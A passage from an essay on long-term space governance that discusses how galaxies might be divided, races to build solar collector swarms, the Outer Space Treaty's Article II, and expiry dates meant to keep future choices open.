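Another reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected to the comparison with sailing to an island, preferring to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters. On this view, people should improve the ship so that it keeps moving to better places, even if it never reaches the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think that people who aim for the island will probably miss it.

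Moorhouse replied that he hoped the two approaches would recommend similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. That seems likely while everyone is still at home, but the recommendations differ once the planters and the wardens have to decide how many galaxies to assign before they leave. If they are confident in their present values, they should divide every galaxy now, since the trade described earlier gives both groups at least 0.9. If they expect to learn a great deal, they might assign only half the distant galaxies and leave the rest unclaimed until they know more. The planters would then give up nearly half of what the full trade would have given them, at least for a while, and both groups would have to trust that nobody else would take the unclaimed half first.

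## 2025 to 2026: early claims on space and how soon they could settle the outcome

In his 2025 essay on persistent path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argued that anyone who takes a distant galaxy might be able to keep it for good. If so, leaving distant galaxies unclaimed is risky, and how people first divide the stars could matter more than anything their descendants agree on later.

### Why the first division could last

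Castles and trenches made territory hard to take until attackers found new ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks this pattern could stop at technological maturity, when there are no new weapons left to invent. If star systems were still much easier to hold than to take then, their owners could keep them indefinitely.

In November 2025, a researcher on space governance guessed that an attacker would need about five times a defender's resources to take a developed star system, and possibly 20 times. An attacker 100 light years away sees the defences as they were a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it then waits a third century to learn whether they worked. The defender can rebuild with local sunlight and materials. A cloud of debris around the system could absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest.

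Even if the guess is right, the defender's advantage protects large owners better than small ones. If attackers needed five times the defender's resources to win, a group could hold out against everyone else combined only if it had more than a sixth of all the resources in the fight. If they needed 20 times as much, the group would need about a twentieth. The planters and the wardens, with half each, would be safe from each other, but a sect with 1 per cent of the stars would need a ratio of 99 to one to hold out against everyone else. Distance would help the sect, because its enemies would have to coordinate their attack across thousands of light years.

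New settlements would be easier to capture. The same researcher thinks that fights between spacecraft favour the attacker, and that a settlement might need about 20 years to build its first large array of solar collectors. A rival who arrived five years after the first settlers could still win the system, so defence-dominance of this kind lets the first to arrive keep a star only if no rival is close behind.

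Today's governments might not stay in charge under a lasting division of space. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back to the Solar System* argues that no government in the Solar System could effectively rule settlements beyond the few closest stars for long. A state that settles a distant star therefore gives up direct control of it. The settlers could hold the star and keep their values for a long time, but the state might have done better to send machines to bring resources home.

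### First come, highest bidder or fair shares

Suppose the planters are 60 per cent of the population and own 10 per cent of the wealth, and the wardens have starships ready 30 years earlier. A first-come rule would give the wardens nearly everything. An auction would give the planters about a tenth, if both groups bid all they had. Equal shares per person would give the planters 60 per cent. If holdings are permanent, the choice of rule largely determines how the stars will be used.

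MacAskill thinks the first-come rule is reasonably likely to prevail by default. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he calls it "seizers keepers", because whichever country or company seizes the resources first would keep them indefinitely. He fears this could waste almost all of the future's potential value. Under this rule, groups benefit from launching before they have thought about what they want, which encourages the kind of race Hanson described in 1998.

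Auctioning stars avoids a physical race for them, and the proceeds could compensate people who end up with none. But an auction could lock in the distribution of wealth on the day of the sale. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* makes a similar objection to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the arrival of AGI goes well. In the scenario's epilogue, people's wealth before AGI shapes permanent property rights over galaxies, and some people buy up galaxies that belonged to others. This leaves a permanent underclass, though its members are rich by 2026 standards. The critic otherwise considers the scenario better than at least 95 per cent of the futures we should expect.

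Equal shares could lead to the same result if people can sell them. If civilisation divided 20 billion reachable galaxies among eight billion people, each person would get two and a half. Someone with no use for galaxies might trade their share for a nicer house, and their descendants could never get the galaxies back.

Deciding who should get a share is also hard. If every mind alive on a certain date receives one, a group could take about 93 per cent of the galaxies by making 100 billion digital copies of its members the week before. If only biological humans count, nearly everyone who ever lives will get nothing, because MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. He says he has no good answer to this, or to how much space should remain a nature reserve, how much people should govern collectively, or whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly. A carefully designed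 allocation could therefore still be a bad one that lasts as long as the others.

*On owning galaxies* criticises the idea that people will one day exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies, because property rights may not survive the arrival of superintelligent machines. A commenter on the piece agrees that their survival isn't obvious, since nobody would get anything if AI had the wrong goals, and an AI that truly cared about humanity might redistribute everything. But the commenter thinks companies may well build AI that simply follows a written specification, in which case property could survive. That possibility makes the allocation rules worth debating.

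### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

If one actor has already taken control of Earth or the Solar System, others will not get to divide the galaxy. The researcher who guessed the five-to-one ratio describes three stages at which one actor could take control. An actor could dominate Earth, probably with the most powerful AI or with self-copying machines. If nobody did, an actor could dominate the Solar System by capturing most of the Sun's energy. If that didn't happen either, the competition would spread to the galaxy. The researcher guesses that about 70 per cent of the long-term future is determined on Earth, 30 per cent around the Sun and almost nothing in the galaxy. These percentages, like the figures below for solar collectors, are one person's subjective estimates.

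The collectors would form a swarm around the Sun, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg designed, but made from asteroids. A thousandth of the Sun's output is nearly 20 billion times as much power as humanity uses now, so even a small part of a full swarm would dwarf every economy on Earth. The researcher expects construction to take 20 to 60 years. Each collector would supply power to make more, so the first mover's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If the first mover began with $500 million and a rival noticed after four years, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Near the end of construction, after about 36 years, the first mover might still have five times as much energy as the rival.

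The groups might not be able to share the Sun peacefully even if they started together. Either could shade the other's collectors by building closer to the Sun, and this could continue until the innermost collectors were too hot to work. The researcher also worries that someone could hide the early stages by pretending to mine asteroids, but is only about 20 per cent confident that this would work, and even then only briefly.

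Commenters disagreed about how fast the machines would multiply. This matters a great deal, because it determines how much a head start is worth.

| Time for the industry to double | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |

Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years for making a collector. The researcher treats this as roughly a doubling time and considers it much too long for an economy run by advanced AI. One commenter calculated that an industry starting with a million tonnes of equipment and doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Carl Shulman has used the same growth rate to argue that a country one year ahead could have loyal robots on the Moon and all the asteroids before its rivals caught up.

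The same commenter argued that such a lead is unlikely to arise, because nobody with the technology would wait a year if they stood to lose so much by it. On this view, the important race is to grow the whole economy, and it starts on Earth. Another commenter suggested that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that the leader would become unbeatable without going to space. The researcher replied that Earth's economy would eventually reach its limits, and that a weaker power could overtake the leader by investing heavily in space first. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as falls on Earth, so growth on Earth is limited compared with growth in space. But whoever reaches Earth's limits first will probably also be best placed to expand beyond them, which suggests that more than 70 per cent might be determined on Earth.

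A third objection is that almost none of the necessary technology exists, and that the groups working on it are small and short of money. Developing it quickly would take a project bigger than the Apollo programme and too large to hide. Radiation would damage the machines, and sending power between planets would be difficult. This is a good argument against a secret takeover, but it is less convincing against an open one, because one group could still win a race that others can see.

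The contest for the Solar System may also begin with control of launches from Earth. In Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The country might then be able to keep rivals out of space, although they could jam its satellites or attack its launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop this ability but refrain from using it.

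The researcher gives the galaxy almost no weight for two reasons. First, an actor that tried to reach the stars before controlling the Sun would have little power for its ships, which might take a century or so to reach even the nearest star. Meanwhile, a rival at home could capture the Sun's energy and block the lasers propelling the ships. Second, if several powers already had swarms of solar collectors, none would be likely to reach everywhere first.

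But this counts only outcomes in which one actor takes control. If many owners divided the galaxy and could hold their shares forever, that would also settle much of the future. If the researcher's own five-to-one guess is right, this outcome is more likely. By MacAskill's standard of persistent path-dependence, the galactic stage should therefore get considerably more than zero.

The researcher also thinks reaching that stage without a common plan would be a disaster, and is about 90 per cent confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe. If one star system in a million did something capable of destroying a galaxy, about 1,000 in a billion would. The same arithmetic applies to systems that create vast suffering. Nobody knows whether anything could destroy a galaxy, and the researcher sees a 60 per cent chance that such risks are real and unavoidable if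 expansion is uncoordinated. However, tying a billion systems to one plan makes it easier for a single tyranny to control them all.

### Launching before the thinking is done

If several powers are racing, they may solve the engineering of fast probes before they work out what to do with the cosmos. A power that delays loses territory, so each one launches as soon as its probes are ready. The probes then carry values that their makers would have rejected after more thought. The race also uses computing power that could have gone into working out what to do with the cosmos.

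Whether a group should join such a race depends on how bad its rushed values are. Suppose that by launching now it would win a share *S* of the galaxies, and would get from each a fraction *q* of the value it could achieve after reflecting. Waiting is better if the group would still win a share larger than *qS*.

Suppose launching now would win the planters half the galaxies. If their present values would achieve 90 per cent of what reflection could, they should wait only if they would still get at least 45 per cent of the galaxies. If their present values would achieve only a tenth, they should wait if they would still get at least 5 per cent. If their present values would achieve only a millionth, they should wait even if they would get just 10,000 galaxies out of 20 billion. People who think that a near-best future is a very narrow target should therefore be the most willing to give up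 galaxies in order to reflect first.

This calculation leaves out what happens in the galaxies the planters lose. If a faster rival would fill them with suffering, the planters have a strong reason to claim them early, even if they don't know how to use them. If the rival would do something nearly as good as the planters would, waiting loses less value than the calculation implies.

A group with a secure lead can also take time to think, and faster probes launched later can overtake slower ones, including any that a defector from the long reflection could send. But if the first fleet travels at 99.9999 per cent of the speed of light, even a beam of light sent five years later would travel five million light years before catching it. Groups can therefore wait safely while engines are still improving, but not once probes can travel at close to the speed of light.

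The groups might also avoid the race without a formal treaty if they understood each other well enough. If very advanced AI systems made the decisions, each might reason that the others were in the same position and would choose as it did, and they could all hold back. Nobody knows whether real systems would reason this way, so relying on it would be unwise.

A more practical answer is to launch probes before deciding what they are for. MacAskill suggests that the first machines to arrive could build an array of radio telescopes and wait for further instructions, much as Christiano's delegates would. Groups in a race would then have to claim galaxies early, but could decide later how to use them. This answers much of the argument, provided that the probes follow later instructions and the people at home keep thinking about what those should be.

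One proponent of the racing argument expects that even a government with no rivals would give these questions a lot of thought by normal standards, but far too little given the stakes. AI advisers might not help as much as people hope, since a system could outperform every human engineer and still be bad at philosophy. These predictions rest mostly on intuition about how governments behave.

### How much this century could settle

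MacAskill estimates in his Forethought essay that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average. For a future that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, this could mean learning enough by 2100 to move the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in either direction. The same estimate could also mean a one in three chance that everything is settled by then and a two in three chance that nothing is.

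He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He also thinks extinction would do less to determine the outcome than people usually suppose. If most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On those figures, there is roughly a one in four chance that nobody would use the space we left behind.

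Under the three-stage model, far more than a third of the outcome could be settled this century. The researcher thinks work on a solar swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060. If the contests for Earth and the Sun both ended before 2100, almost everything would be decided by then. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and neither comes from a formal calculation, but they conflict on whether most of the outcome will still be open in 2100.

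Both depend on AGI arriving soon. In 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. In July 2026, Metaculus gave October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system. A more cautious forecaster might put the chance of AGI at 40 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100.

The more cautious view hardly changes MacAskill's estimate for the century. Even if nothing could be settled without AGI, lowering the probability of AGI by 2100 from 90 to 80 per cent would reduce his estimate only from a third to about 30 per cent. But the view greatly changes how long people have to prepare. They would have six years if AGI arrived in 2032 and 24 if it arrived in 2050. Much of that time may go unused, because MacAskill expects decision-makers to take space settlement seriously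 only a few years before it begins.

### Keeping the choice open

Governments could try to delay large-scale settlement until they know more. Forethought suggests banning the use of certain kinds or amounts of space resources, or requiring international approval. One possible rule would bar any country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output, or claiming most of the accessible stars and galaxies, this century. This would prevent a single owner, but three companies could still take a third each.

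A rule could also take effect only once a certain condition is met, such as AI starting to improve itself explosively or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. People who think the condition will never be met have little reason to object to the rule. But there might not be much time to act once it is met. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, a space economy at 1 per cent would overtake it in less than seven years if it doubled every year, or less than seven months if it doubled every month. Governments would therefore have to agree on the details before the rule took effect.

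Toby Ord proposes that new laws and treaties include a short clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System or claims anything there. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass without much opposition. Another version would allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. This could be hard to enforce, because a self-copying machine hidden on a research probe might weigh as little as 30 grams, by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures.

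80,000 Hours' *Space governance* is less optimistic about delay, warning that long delays may require more international agreement than is achievable, because companies want profits and states fear that their rivals will dominate space. It describes advance agreements on how to allocate property, resolve disputes and restrict weapons as more promising. These would reduce the incentive to race, but the parties would have to choose an allocation rule while they still know very little about what they are dividing.

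Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes a way to enforce an agreement after the groups have separated. Every probe that leaves the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI that nobody could overrule. It would protect property rights and stop settlers from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or destroying the universe. Under the proposal, governments might have to delay launches until they had reflected enough to settle the rules.

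Watchmen have to prevent violations because nobody could punish violators in time. Forethought points out that news of cheating would take a very long time to reach all of the cheater's possible trading partners. Raising taxes for shared projects, such as defence against aliens, would also be difficult. The watchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable, since even a failure rate of one in a billion would leave about 100 star systems in the Milky Way without a working watchman. Forethought says that perfect reliability is impossible today but that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may eventually allow it.

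A reliable watchman would also enforce mistakes. If the planters and the wardens had taken watchmen with them, the watchmen would still be enforcing the treaty's flawed clause on suffering. The designers could let the watchmen accept amendments from home, but then whoever controlled the amendments could rule every settlement within reach. Keeping the list of rules very short would limit the damage, but it would not have saved the planters, because almost anyone's list would include a ban on suffering.

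### What Article II covers

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Its wording isn't limited to the Solar System, so it appears to cover other stars too.

Nelson and Schuman, in *Return to the Moon*, explain that other articles still allow a state to hold a place without owning it. Article VIII gives states control over their equipment and people in space. Article XII recognises stations and installations, and lets the state that built them control access by requiring advance notice. Article IX requires everyone else to respect existing activities and to consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with them. A base can therefore occupy part of the Moon without breaking Article II, and nobody has established how long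 it may stay. Equipment from the Apollo missions has been there for more than 50 years.

In August 2025, Sean Duffy, then acting head of the American space agency NASA, said the United States wanted to reach the best part of the Moon first and "claim that for America". NASA was planning to put a nuclear reactor there by 2030. Nelson and Schuman note that NASA's directive on the reactor did not announce a change of policy, but they worry that such language makes territorial ambitions seem more acceptable. The Lowy Institute's *Moon governance in the spotlight after Artemis II* adds that only a few areas near the lunar south pole suit a long stay. The first country to build there could gradually gain priority without claiming sovereignty.

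Settlers at another star could use the same reasoning to surround it with installations, deny that they had appropriated it and object to anyone who interfered. The treaty's effect on private companies is even less certain. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from the Moon and asteroids, and Forethought says it is still unclear which private uses of space would violate the treaty. Article II therefore prevents countries from formally dividing the stars among themselves, but does little to stop the first arrivals from keeping what they occupy.

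### Temporary rules that become permanent

A rule meant to keep the future open could itself cause lock-in. As Hanson argued about the long reflection, a government strong enough to keep everyone at home may never let them leave. MacAskill sees a similar danger in a global commitment to only a few minimal moral norms, which could lead step by step to much fuller control, as with rulers who reach lock-in escape velocity.

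MacAskill's main safeguard is an expiry date. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years because the Earth belongs to the living. This argument is weaker if the living never die, although MacAskill suspects that, over a long enough time, we should treat a person's future self as somebody else.

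Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that temporary agreements can work. Its members signed interim agreements, began to renegotiate them after five years and brought permanent ones into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. However, MacAskill acknowledges that groups may use up a huge amount of resources competing for influence whenever an agreement comes up for renewal.

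Twenty years might also be far too long for a society of fast digital minds. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If the limit were 20 times this year's total and computing doubled every year, the law would run out in its fifth year. The law would expire sooner if thinking sped up, but anyone who wanted to end it early could build more computers.

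It also matters what happens if the groups can't agree on renewal. A group that expects to win the race can end a ban on settlement by refusing to renew it, if the ban lapses without unanimous support. But if the ban continues until everyone votes to lift it, the wardens can keep it in place forever. A compromise might require a large majority for the first renewal and a larger one for each renewal after that.

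Expiry dates work better for bans than for permissions. The groups can lift a ban on launches after 20 years having lost almost none of the reachable universe. But if they permit launches for 20 years and then change their minds, the probes will already be up to 20 light years away, and nobody can catch them if they fly at the maximum possible speed. Ending the permission would therefore not stop the settlement of any star that a probe was already heading for.

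Distance eventually makes even a temporary ban permanent. Intelsat's members could renegotiate because they all lived on the same planet, but the planters and the wardens can't renew a treaty every 20 years when each message takes 2,000 years to arrive. If the treaty lapses by default, they will lose its protections before their first messages arrive, and if it continues by default, they will be bound by the version in force when they left.
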